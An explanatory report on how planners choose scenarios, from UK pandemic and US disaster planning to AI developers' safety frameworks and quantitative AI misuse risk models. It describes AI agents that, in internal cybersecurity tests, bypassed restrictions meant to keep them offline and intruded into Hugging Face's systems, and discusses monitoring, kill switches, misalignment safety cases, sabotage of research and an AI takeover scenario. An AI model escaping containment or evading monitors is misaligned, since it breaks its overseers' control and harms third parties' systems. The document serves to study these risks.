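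The advice makes more sense for plans than for purchases. It costs officials little to write down who would run a tracing system and under what legal powers, so they can do this even for a fairly unlikely disease. Before keeping thousands of trained tracers on standby, they have to compare the cost with the chance of needing them.

#### The officials' defence

Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office's emergency planning unit from 2016 to 2020, told the inquiry that nobody could reasonably plan for everything. The system was meant to use risk assessment to build capabilities and then adapt them quickly. She said her unit didn't have the capacity to develop several pandemic scenarios. Its budget in 2018–19 was £17.7 million.

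Hargreaves adds that the assessment was designed to prepare the country for consequences that many emergencies share. The 2019 influenza assumptions included mass illness, disruption to schools and the health service, and changes in public behaviour, all of which also occurred with Covid-19. Experts at the time thought coronaviruses were less likely than influenza to cause a pandemic.

Preparing for shared consequences is reasonable, and it produced some useful results, including the draft law. This approach explains why officials didn't need a plan for every virus, but not why they had no scenario for a type of disease that would call for different measures. The small budget is a fair excuse for not analysing dozens of pandemics, but one more scenario would have cost very little compared with the vaccines and antivirals the government was already paying for.

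Planners already had weekly illness rates, hospital admissions and staff absence for influenza, so more detail about it wouldn't have solved the problem. They needed to vary a few features that change the response, such as how a disease spreads, how deadly it is, and whether any drug works against it. Hallett suggests planning for diseases that kill anywhere from 0.01% to 10% of the people who catch them. If 33 million people fell ill, between 3,300 and 3.3 million would die, and a lockdown that is justified to prevent 3.3 million deaths could be absurd for 3,300.

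### What has changed since the pandemic

The 2022 assessment included a more general pandemic scenario and several scenarios for some other risks, such as animal and plant diseases. In its reply to the inquiry, the UK Government (2025) agreed that planning should not rely on a single reasonable worst case and said departments must now produce several varied scenarios. Officials update the assessment several times a year instead of every two years. In 2023 they added an analysis of risks that could cause or worsen one another, which Hallett had found missing from the 2022 version.

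The government kept the reasonable worst case as its benchmark for general response capabilities, those it could use in many different emergencies. This could repeat the old problem if officials use one benchmark for everything, because they would need one disease to set the number of hospital beds and another to set the number of contact tracers.

Its plans for health and social care are more promising in this respect. The Department of Health and Social Care is preparing a plan for diseases spread through breathing, to be followed by plans for those spread by mouth, by blood or sex, by touch, and by insects and other carriers. These classes are broad enough to include diseases that nobody has identified, and each requires different equipment. For instance, masks and ventilation help against a respiratory virus but do little against diseases carried by mosquitoes.

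The government announced £460 million for pandemic preparedness and health protection in its autumn 2024 budget. It held a national pandemic exercise, Pegasus, in the autumn of 2025. By 2026 it had promised to pilot an assessment based on how well prepared the country is for a risk instead of how likely the risk is. Such an assessment could show where the country is weakest, but officials would still have to decide which weaknesses are worth the cost of fixing.

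### America's fifteen scenarios

The United States began with a fixed national set of scenarios. In December 2003 President George W. Bush ordered a national preparedness goal, and officials led by the White House's Homeland Security Council wrote the 15 National Planning Scenarios. Twelve described attacks, including a nuclear explosion, a release of anthrax and a cyberattack. The others were an influenza pandemic, an earthquake and a hurricane. Each scenario described the event, its casualties and the damage in some detail, but gave no probability.

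Officials used the scenarios to list the tasks responders would have to carry out. They then grouped the most important tasks into 36 "target capabilities", such as search and rescue or caring for people who had lost their homes. A small number of demanding scenarios were meant to cover the range of capabilities the country needed.

In July 2005 GAO, Congress's auditor, examined whether the emphasis on terrorism had distorted the requirements. It found that 30 of the 36 capabilities were needed for both attacks and other disasters, so choosing mostly attack scenarios had distorted the list of capabilities less than critics might have expected. That choice could still distort the amounts required. Cities preparing for anthrax or a flood both need medical care, but they need different numbers of beds and different drugs.

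A month later, Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans and the Gulf Coast. The hurricane scenario had assumed about 1,000 deaths, and Katrina killed more. The federal government had imagined roughly the right kind of disaster, but hadn't yet used the scenario to secure enough transport, shelter and supplies. In 2010 GAO reported that the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had made only limited progress in developing a way to measure the country's capabilities.

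### Local targets

President Obama ordered a new approach in 2011, and from 2012 FEMA had states and large cities set their own targets through threat assessments such as Oklahoma's. Each community bases its targets on the realistic threats that would most strain its capabilities. A target might be to shelter 20,000 people within 24 hours and keep the shelters open for two weeks. The community then reports how much of the target it can meet.

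Communities choose which threats to plan for, which suits a country where Florida faces hurricanes and California faces earthquakes. They consider likelihood when they choose, but they don't have to give a probability for the event each target is based on. This makes it hard to tell whether a target reflects a disaster expected once in 50 years or once in 5,000.

GAO reported in 2020 that states and cities had spent most of their federal preparedness grants on capabilities they already rated fairly highly, while their capabilities for recovering from disasters remained weak. FEMA had not yet worked out what it would take to close the country's gaps in capability, or told Congress how much that would cost.

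Adding up the local results wouldn't answer the question, because the size of a gap depends on the scenario a community chooses. A city that can shelter 10,000 people meets half its target if it plans for an earthquake that would leave 20,000 homeless, but only a fifth if it plans for a larger, rarer one that would leave 50,000 homeless. To compare that city's gap with another's, FEMA would need to know how likely the earthquake each city planned for was.

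## How do AI developers and regulators choose the scenarios behind safety requirements?

AI developers write most of their own safety requirements. They start from scenarios in which a model helps someone cause a disaster or causes one itself. These scenarios are usually short and have no assigned probability. The model's capabilities trigger the safeguards.

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* announcement, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses the term "if-then" commitments for rules that require the company to add stricter safeguards if a model passes a certain capability level. To write such a rule, a developer picks a path to severe harm, identifies the capability it depends on, sets a threshold for that capability and decides which safeguards to require once a model passes it.

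The table follows two thresholds through these steps. The biological threshold comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026. The cyber threshold comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2. OpenAI last updated that version in April 2025 and said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework.

| Step | Anthropic: known biological or chemical weapons | OpenAI: "Critical" cyber level |
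|---|---|---|
| Path to severe harm | Individuals or groups make or obtain a weapon and use it, with potentially catastrophic results | An attacker breaks into military systems, industrial systems or OpenAI's own |
| Capability | Helping people make and use such weapons | Finding and exploiting security flaws |
| Threshold | The model significantly helps people with only a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | The model does this in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal |
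| Safeguards due | Filters on dangerous requests, exemptions only for trusted users, continual testing of the filters, and security controls | Stop development until the company has specified adequate safeguards |

### Following the thresholds through

Anthropic's biological scenario specifies the attackers' skill and the scale of the harm, which change the requirement, but leaves out their motive and target. For weapons that nobody has made before, Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs, and harm at least comparable to that of Covid-19. A model crosses the threshold for these weapons if it can replace one of the few hundred leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic revised this threshold in May 2026 to match the scenario more closely (Anthropic, 2026).

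Anthropic recommends that developers protect their models against this stronger team at roughly the fourth of RAND's five security levels. Its own, less demanding plan is to extend protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more uses. Since February 2026 it has separated what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It argues that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. That could well happen, but any developer can make the same argument, so a threshold set on this basis won't restrain any developer unless the others accept it too.

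Anthropic uses likelihood to describe what counts as safe. For known weapons, it wants developers to make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. Because this standard gives no number, people can disagree about whether a safeguard meets it. If the annual chance of a catastrophe rose from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, one reviewer could object that it had doubled, while another could consider it still tiny.

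Anthropic tests its filters by trying to get round them. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that by October 2026 the company had built an automated system for this and compared it with the outside researchers it pays to find weaknesses in its biological filters. The goal was for the system to match or exceed what all of those researchers could find together. This is a demanding test, but it doesn't show how often a real attacker would get through.

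On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, met its Critical threshold for cyber capabilities. It paused much of the work on Astra as a result. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it concluded that the model did meet the threshold and set out stronger safeguards for its release.

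Acting on "cannot rule out" is cautious, because even a 20% chance that a model had crossed the threshold would trigger the safeguards. But that 20% is about what the model can do, so it is a poor guide to how likely a disaster is. The framework also didn't specify the Critical safeguards, so OpenAI had to decide what was adequate when its product was already finished or nearly finished. An outside reviewer would have had no earlier standard to compare that decision with.

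When version 2 of the framework appeared, the blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the Critical cyber threshold extremely high and the High threshold below it vague. Astra reached the Critical threshold within 17 months. The post also warned that AI could greatly strengthen human hackers before automating their work. That warning still applies, because the Critical threshold requires a model to work without human help.

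### Which scenarios get in

OpenAI applies five tests before it sets thresholds for a capability and tracks it closely:

- **Plausible:** someone can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** evaluators can test for the capability.
- **Severe:** the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
- **Net new:** people could not already do the same thing, at the same scale and cost, with the tools of about 2021.
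- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** the harm is immediate, or nobody can stop it once it has begun.

None of these five tests uses a probability. OpenAI first asks whether a capability presents a "real risk", which must involve some judgement of likelihood, but a path with a one-in-a-million chance could pass all five.

The tests can also exclude likely harms. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that they cover only specific, measurable things that might go wrong. OpenAI puts dangers that nobody can measure yet in "research categories", which it studies without setting the same kind of thresholds. Mowshowitz thinks the fifth test is the only technical reason for leaving out persuasion. He accepts that a developer can deal with some harms after they start, but points out that people persuaded by an AI may not want to undo the result.

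### What the European code requires

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks for both scenarios and ratings. Signing it is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most capable models, its safety and security chapter asks them to:

1. Identify the large-scale risks. Four are always on the list: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation.
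2. Write scenarios for each risk, in whatever number and detail are appropriate.
3. Model how the risk could develop, building on those scenarios.
4. Estimate the probability and severity of the harm.
5. Decide whether the risk is acceptable, using tiers defined in advance.

The code requires an estimate, but not a precise one. The estimate can be a range of percentages, a score, or a phrase such as "unlikely". A developer who multiplies scores on a matrix can misrank risks, just as disaster planners do.

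OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets the code and a similar Californian law. It covers harmful manipulation, which is close to the risk Mowshowitz complained was missing, although OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and prefers to monitor this risk after release. It also classes harm as severe if one incident causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, far below the threshold of thousands of deaths in OpenAI's own *Preparedness Framework*.

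OpenAI says it estimates the probability and severity of harm for three of the four risks, but not for manipulation. Its published tiers, though, describe what a model can do and contain no probabilities. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that capability scores are inputs to a risk model and can't replace its result. A model that can find flaws in a power company's software does more harm if many criminals have access to it and the company is slow to fix the flaws. To estimate the harm from a capability, a developer needs the rest of the scenario and an estimate for each step.

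### How safety cases use scenarios

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Each scenario is an objection that the developer has to answer. For example, if a model might secretly sabotage its developer's research, the developer has to show that the model can't do it, that it wouldn't, or that someone would catch it in time.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes an argument of this kind about misalignment, where a model has goals or habits its developers didn't intend. Anthropic claims, among other things, that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe undetected misalignment is "very unlikely" to affect everything a model does, and that if it does, safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The report then assesses specific pathways to harm.

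The strength of the conclusion depends on what those phrases mean. If "very unlikely" means 5% and "somewhat likely" means 60%, there is a 2% chance that such misalignment exists and the safeguards fail. If they mean 1% and 80%, the chance is 0.2%.

Anthropic claims that "threat modeling is sufficient", meaning that no important pathway is missing. An argument built on a list of scenarios needs this claim, which is hard to prove, as Rasmussen's team admitted about reactor accidents. Touzet and colleagues argue that safety cases don't aim to map every path to harm, so developers should base them on a separate risk model. According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR, which evaluates AI models, questioned the report's method but agreed that the risk was low.

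### AI 2027, a detailed story about the future

The best-known detailed AI scenario is *AI 2027*, which former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company whose models take over more and more AI research and far surpass people by the end of 2027. In one ending, the AI escapes human control and kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down and people stay in charge.

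AI 2027 aims to be as accurate a prediction as possible and invites others to write competing scenarios. Herman Kahn, by contrast, defended his scenarios by saying they weren't predictions. Because AI 2027 is meant as a prediction, its detail counts against it under the conjunction rule, by which adding events to a story can't make the whole story more probable. A story with dozens of dated events involving particular governments, companies and models is almost certain to be wrong somewhere, and critics objected that so specific a sequence was very improbable.

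Kokotajlo and his co-authors admitted that predicting such events accurately was impossible. They thought the attempt was still worthwhile, as it is when the US military plays out a war over Taiwan, because people who work through the whole story notice questions they would otherwise miss. Concrete predictions also let readers check later who was right. In separate forecasts, they gave probabilities for when important capabilities would arrive. They explained that 2027 was their most likely single year, which can be true of a year with only a 15% or 20% chance, and that their median dates were somewhat later.

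This answer is good for readers who take the story as one example of fast AI progress, but weaker for those who remember the plot and forget the forecasts. The plot may raise their estimates, as the invasion of Poland did for the forecasters in Istanbul.

In early 2026 the authors graded their predictions for 2025. They found that progress on the things they could measure had run at about 65% of the pace in the story, and that most of their other predictions were on track. At that pace, a development that the story places two years after publication would take about three. The predictions could be graded because they were detailed, whereas nobody can grade "AI may advance quickly". But the authors were grading their own predictions, and 2025 was the least dramatic part of the story. The accuracy of that part is some evidence about the speed of progress but very little about whether an AI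 would later turn on its makers.

### RAND's advice on using forecasts

In the RAND review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) suggest how governments could plan with forecasts like these. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI able to do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Language models drafted most of the text, which the researchers then checked and revised, correcting invented references they found.

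AI developers and regulators consider forecasts of AI progress too unreliable to treat any single date as a target. In a survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 in one year. The median date for automating all jobs was 2116, 69 years after the 2047 estimate. Rewording a question about the same milestone can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years.

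Sarma and colleagues would treat forecasts as scenarios. They write that defence planners don't wait for agreement on the probability of a war before preparing for it. Instead, planners choose scenarios that are plausible, consequential and demanding. Sarma and colleagues argue that officials should do the same for AI, and should also decide in advance which events would make them reconsider, such as AI carrying out more than half of all AI research.

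The triggers are the strongest part of this advice because officials can watch for an event without agreeing on when it will happen. The three tests for choosing scenarios are less useful for deciding how much to spend, since an invented catastrophe can pass all of them. Sarma and colleagues add that preparing for harder scenarios often produces tools that also help in easier ones. Every bounding case relies on the same assumption, which did not hold for Britain's influenza plan.

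They also want forecasts of how a decision would change the outcome. An official who knows only that an event has a 20% chance of happening can't tell whether a particular policy would reduce that chance. With estimates of the chance with and without the policy, the official could compare the difference with the policy's cost.

### When developers' own agents broke out

In July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests bypassed restrictions meant to keep them off the internet. They entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Anthropic then found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations.

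OpenAI had outlined such an event 15 months earlier in its *Preparedness Framework*, which warned that a model with strong cyber skills and the ability to act for long periods without direction might bypass the restrictions and monitoring around it. The company could then lose its ability to control every other risk. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, published before the intrusion, also described models that find and exploit gaps in monitoring.

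The scenario had been written down, but its requirements didn't fully cover the situation in which it happened. At the High cyber level, OpenAI required safeguards against misuse before outside release, and safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use. The agents in July were taking part in a test. Long-range autonomy was still a research category, and OpenAI had put off deciding which safeguards each level of it should trigger. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped.

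The developers also had reason to overlook such events because of how they defined severe harm. A break-in at one company doesn't kill anyone, and Anthropic's scenario for misaligned models concerns sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe more likely. But a smaller incident can show that a larger one is possible, as the stuck valve at Davis-Besse did before Three Mile Island. Developers whose frameworks track only catastrophes need another way to learn from these warnings.

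OpenAI changed several requirements afterwards. The table lists each one with the failure it guards against. It is based on *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), The Next Web's report and Raj's *Stopped in 35 secs* (2026).

| New requirement | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|
| No live internet access while the most advanced models train | A model gets out of its restricted environment |
| Monitoring of the most capable training runs, which adds about 20% to the computing needed | A model misbehaves and nobody notices |
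| An approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent | Researchers start a dangerous job without recognizing the danger |
| A central system that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds | The job's own software fails to stop it |

These measures are fairly broad, so OpenAI didn't have to predict the next agent's motive. Cutting a training system off from the internet helps whether a model is pursuing a hidden goal, trying too hard to pass a test or following a criminal's instructions.

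The 35-second requirement still needs a scenario to justify it. The 35 seconds start at the decision to stop a job, so they exclude the time it takes to notice a problem. If a monitor took ten minutes to detect a problem, reducing the 35 seconds to zero would shorten the total by only about 6%. To know whether that is worth the effort, OpenAI would have to estimate how much damage an agent could do in each minute.

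A second incident tested the new arrangements in September, when a research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, OpenAI says its monitoring detected the access. The company paused the training of its most powerful models and resumed on 1 October with the models disconnected from the internet. The incident is some evidence for requiring both isolation and monitoring, because the monitoring caught a failure of isolation.

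Anthropic's response shows how the choice of remedy depends on the class of event to which people assign an incident. According to a list of criticisms that Mowshowitz reproduces, the company told Congress that its models' intrusions were best understood as the result of misconfigured tests rather than misaligned goals, and later retreated from that letter. Setting up tests more carefully would fix a misconfiguration, but it wouldn't be enough if the models' own tendencies contributed, because the same behaviour could appear elsewhere.

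The requirements were still changing at the end of the year. In November Anthropic activated part of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). It then delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to meet higher safety and security standards. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, chief executive Dario Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. He also called for laws that would make developers assess risks before training a new frontier model and let regulators block models with unacceptable risks.

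OpenAI proposed a different kind of threshold within hours. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the company suggests shared limits on how capable models may become, with each developer proving that its safeguards are adequate before it passes the next limit. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A general limit could guard against dangers that no scenario describes. But a perplexity score doesn't show whether the danger is a weapon, a cyberattack or an escaped agent, so developers would still need scenarios to decide which safeguards to build. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the scores are hard to compare between companies, and outsiders can't verify the ones OpenAI has published.

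## What do probabilities add to scenarios of AI misuse?

When an AI system passes a capability threshold, its developer learns that the system could help attackers, but not how much more harm to expect or how much of that harm a safeguard would prevent. Estimating these amounts requires a risk model with a number for each step between the AI and the harm. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, an organisation that studies how to manage AI risks, explain how to build one in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. A companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to cyberattacks in which people use AI.

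### From a scenario to a total

The method has six steps:

1. Choose a few scenarios from the whole range of risks. Each combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a type of attack.
2. Break each scenario into parts that someone can estimate: how many attackers there are, how often each one tries, how likely each necessary step is to succeed, and how much damage a successful attack does.
3. Estimate every part as it would be without AI, using past incidents, official and industry reports, and expert review.
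4. For each part, pick a measure of what an AI system can do. This is usually a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks.
5. Ask experts how each part would change if attackers had an AI system that could do those tasks up to a given level of difficulty.
6. Combine the estimates into a range for the yearly damage, with and without AI.

In the first step, Murray and colleagues chose nine cyberattack scenarios to model from 560 possible combinations of the categories they used. They favoured attacks that have been common in the past, and dropped combinations that seemed unrealistic, that AI would hardly affect or that nearly repeated another. Dropping a combination as unrealistic is a judgement of plausibility, so even this method begins by screening scenarios without giving them numerical probabilities.

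In the second step, Murray and colleagues had to decide how much detail to include. A narrow question is often easier to answer than a broad one, and a risk model with many steps can show which step holds attackers back. But an expert who judges the broad question "will they get in?" can allow for every way of getting in, while a list of narrower questions will miss some. Experts may also picture different attacks as they answer, so that their combined answers describe no possible attack. The researchers therefore stop dividing a step once an expert can estimate it. They also leave a step whole if there are data on how often it succeeds but not on how it succeeds. This is a good test for detail in any rated scenario, because the only details included are those that improve an estimate.

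### How small changes multiply

The table shows a greatly simplified risk model with invented figures. In the model, criminal groups attack companies, and each attack has four steps that must all succeed.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per group each year | 40 | 50 |
| Chance of success at each step, given success so far | 50% | 60% |
| Chance that all four steps succeed | 6.25% | about 13% |
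| Successful attacks each year | 250 | 778 |
| Damage per successful attack | $200,000 | $220,000 |
| Damage each year | $50 million | $171 million |

AI raises each estimated part by at most a quarter, but yearly damage more than triples. A developer who tested only one step would see its chance of success rise from 50% to 60% and might think the change is unimportant.

Errors multiply in the same way. The right-hand column depends on seven estimates: the number of groups, the number of attempts, four chances of success and the damage. If all seven are 30% too high, the total is too high by a factor of 1.3⁷, or about 6.3. If each is wrong by that much but in a random direction, some of the errors cancel, and the total is typically wrong by a factor of about two. Errors are likely to be in the same direction when they have a common cause, such as an expert who overrates AI in general.

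Multiplying averages can also give the wrong result when the quantities are related. Suppose AI is equally likely to help criminals a lot, in which case 200 groups attack and 20% of attempts succeed, or only a little, in which case 100 groups attack and 5% succeed. If each group tries once, the average number of successes is 22.5, but multiplying the average number of groups by the average success rate gives only 18.75. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model this link, although easier attacks would probably attract more attackers.

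### What the nine cyber models found

The nine scenarios range from amateurs who send deceptive emails to leading states that spy on other governments. Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of them, in which organised criminals hold a small company's data to ransom. Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The risk model had ten parts and five levels of AI ability, so a full set of answers consisted of 50 estimates. For each estimate, an expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. The experts then discussed their answers and estimated again.

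That took too long to repeat eight times, so for the other scenarios the team had the AI system Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented cybersecurity experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values. To combine the estimates, a computer picked one expert at random, drew a value for each part from that expert's ranges and multiplied the values. It repeated this many times to get a spread of possible totals.

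In seven of the nine scenarios, expected yearly damage was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI. It generally rose further if attackers had an AI system that could do every task in the two benchmarks the team used. With the 2025 AI, expected damage increased most in the scenario with deceptive emails. Neither skilled nor unskilled attackers consistently benefited more from AI, and no single part of the risk model explained most of the increase across the scenarios.

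The estimates are very uncertain. When the team ran the ransom scenario with both human and simulated experts, the human experts expected far larger increases in total damage, in places more than ten times as large. The simulated experts' estimates of the chances of success were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These quantities are multiplied together, so if two are each 70% lower, the total is 91% lower.

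The human experts also disagreed with one another, and a few very high estimates strongly affected the result. Their average increase was above the middle half of the simulated outcomes. This can easily happen when every expert has equal weight. If eight experts think AI will double the damage and a ninth thinks AI will multiply it by 50, the average is just over sevenfold, which none of them expects.

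In the two remaining scenarios, espionage by leading states and ransom attacks on large companies, AI appeared to reduce the damage. The simulated experts did give a reason, which was that AI tools of the time could slow or mislead skilled attackers. But Murray and colleagues trace part of the fall to the way the simulated experts stated their uncertainty. Suppose the most likely number of attacks without AI is 10 a year, but it could be anywhere from 1 to 100. The team's formula for averaging such a range counts the most likely value four times:

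(1 + 4 × 10 + 100) / 6 = 23.5.

If a simulated expert keeps the most likely value at 10 but gives a range of 5 to 15 with AI, the average falls to 10 and the estimated number of attacks falls by more than half. A developer who saw only the total might conclude that AI makes large companies safer.

Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but they think the results can still help people set priorities, for instance by showing which step of an attack AI helps most. Using the results this way is reasonable when the same error affects everything being compared. Comparisons between scenarios are less reliable, because the averages had much larger errors in some scenarios than in others.

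### Comparing the result with a limit

Aviation regulators state how much risk they will accept. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Regulators have no comparable number for AI misuse, but Murray and colleagues outline how they could use one. Regulators would work out how much of the wider risk a scenario represents, give it a share of the overall limit, calculate how well safeguards must work to stay within that share, and test whether the safeguards work that well.

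Suppose a regulator will accept at most $500 million a year in extra damage from all AI-assisted attacks of a certain kind, and the invented scenario above accounts for a fifth of it. The limit for that scenario is then $100 million. AI adds $121 million, so safeguards must prevent at least $21 million of damage, or about 17% of the increase. If tests showed that the developer's safeguards would prevent only 10%, the regulator could delay the release until they improved.

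But this answer is very sensitive to the estimates. In the next table, only the chance of success at each step with AI changes.

| Chance at each step with AI | Extra damage each year | Share of it that safeguards must prevent |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | $71 million | None |
| 60% | $121 million | 17% |
| 65% | $186 million | 46% |

Few experts could tell whether the true figure was 60% or 55%, yet whether the developer needs any safeguards depends on that difference. The scenario's share of the wider risk matters just as much. If it is a tenth instead of a fifth, the limit falls to $50 million and, at the 60% estimate, safeguards must prevent 59% of the increase. That share would be hard to estimate, because Murray and colleagues often had to narrow their scenarios to make them accurate, and can't say how total cyber risk would change.

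A regulator could partly address this by basing the requirement on a cautious estimate. In the example, it could require safeguards that prevent 46% of the extra damage unless the developer has evidence that the 65% figure is too high. This gives the developer a reason to pay for better evidence, but it makes the requirement stricter whenever experts are unsure, even if the real risk is small.

A limit on average damage also does little to rule out a catastrophe, because many small attacks and one rare, enormous attack can produce the same average. The ranges in the nine risk models show how unsure the experts are about the average, not how bad the worst year might be. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling extreme losses separately, and note that decision-makers may prefer a limit on the probability of exceeding a certain loss. Decision-makers could read that probability from a curve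 like Kaplan and Garrick's, but experts would find it even harder to estimate. The nine models count all harm in dollars, although attacks on infrastructure can kill people.

#### Who would do the work?

Touzet and colleagues suggest that developers build the risk models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance before certifying a system for release. The European code of practice already calls for "state of the art" risk modelling by developers but doesn't define the term. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that there is no agreement on what it should mean. The report draws on a workshop with 22 experts in AI, cybersecurity and risk. Several of its authors work at SaferAI, so its criticisms of the method come partly from people who developed it.

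Workshop participants thought that no organisation should both audit a developer and provide services to it. They wanted developers to share the general structure of their risk models widely but give sensitive details only to trusted bodies, since a precise account of the weakest defence could help an attacker. They also suggested legal protection for anyone who reports a risk in good faith before there is a remedy, because fear of lawsuits might otherwise keep people quiet.

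Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they studied, including aviation and finance, combine probabilities with fixed requirements that apply no matter how unlikely an event is. They recommend the same for AI, but point out that developers can't fully explain how their systems work and so can't guarantee how those systems will behave. Some fixed requirements, such as OpenAI's rule against live internet access during training, don't need that guarantee.

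### Reasons to doubt the totals

One objection is that the numbers come from only nine experts, and some of their answers were odd. One expert gave a value with AI that was a third of the value without it, and another gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability. The simulated experts cost much less but sometimes estimated a lower risk from a more capable AI system, which makes little sense if that system can also do everything the weaker one can. Jackson and colleagues also point out that asking an AI system how dangerous AI systems are is somewhat circular, especially if future systems can recognise that people are evaluating them. Murray and colleagues reply that the nuclear industry also relies on expert judgement where data are scarce, and that written estimates at least let critics see where they disagree. This is a good argument for publishing the estimates, but it doesn't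 make them accurate enough to set a limit.

Benchmarks may also fail to predict what attackers can do. Workshop participants considered them most useful for showing that a capability exists, and much less useful for showing how often people would use it or how much harm would follow. The two benchmarks in the cyber study consist of competition puzzles and flaws in real software, and neither tests how well an AI system can deceive people. The scenario with the largest increase depends on deception, so the experts had to infer that ability from technical tests. The increase may still be real, since AI systems can write convincing emails, but the benchmark scores are weak evidence of its size.

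Attackers and defenders also adapt to each other, but each risk model describes a fixed attack against fixed defences. Murray and colleagues left out improvements in defence because they expect attackers to adopt AI sooner than defenders. They also assumed that attackers can get round an AI system's safeguards, so their totals show what could happen if the safeguards failed completely. Both choices raise the totals. Jackson and several co-authors have proposed another kind of risk model that includes defenders' measures, but the number of estimates it needs can grow very quickly as the model expands, and its standard form can't represent attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other.

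The workshop participants preferred to update risk models when something important changes, such as the release of a much more capable system, rather than only on fixed dates. This requires developers to record the assumption behind each number. If they assumed that a step needs a skilled person, they should make a new estimate when an AI system does that step alone in a test. The cyber study's "current" AI dates from October 2025, and OpenAI placed Astra at its Critical cyber level less than a year later.

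Even if the estimates for nine scenarios were accurate, their total would leave out all other scenarios. Jackson and colleagues therefore suggest treating many such totals as lower bounds, which can help to compare remedies but can't show that a system is safe. However, a total is a lower bound only if the estimates for the modelled scenarios aren't too high. They may be too high because they leave out safeguards and better defences, so the total could be either too low or too high.

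Murray and colleagues knew that their selection favoured familiar attacks. Experts had suggested new kinds, including attacks by AI agents acting on their own, but the team thought these would probably account for only a small part of the risk over the following 12 months. Seven months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Like the tsunami at Fukushima, the intrusion belonged to a class of events that the rated scenarios had left out. One intrusion doesn't show that the team misjudged the size of the risk, since ordinary cybercrime may still have caused far more damage.

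A long calculation may also look more exact than its inputs. The workshop participants doubted that very detailed risk models were worth the effort when the data were so poor. They were also right to worry about hidden connections between a model's parts. Five parts form 10 pairs that might be related, and ten parts form 45. Most current risk models treat the parts as independent, although an AI system that is good at one step of an attack is likely to be good at others.

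Their main remedy was to build several risk models on different assumptions and compare the results. Suppose yearly damage is $100 million in one model and $1 billion in another, but in both, the same safeguard prevents more damage than any other. A developer could reasonably choose that safeguard first without knowing which total is right. If both models relied on the same benchmarks or experts, though, their agreement would be much weaker evidence. Agreement about the best safeguard also wouldn't settle whether the damage exceeded a legal limit of $500 million.

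### Checks against experiments and incidents

The checks so far have mostly tested the process, not the predictions. In one, Murray and colleagues secretly changed 3 of the 12 probabilities, along with the reasons for them, before sending a risk model to an expert reviewer. The reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging, but it shows only that one reviewer noticed figures the team had deliberately made wrong. In a separate comparison, the simulated experts' answers closely followed those of one group of human experts but not those of a second. Where the groups disagree, matching one of them is little evidence of accuracy.

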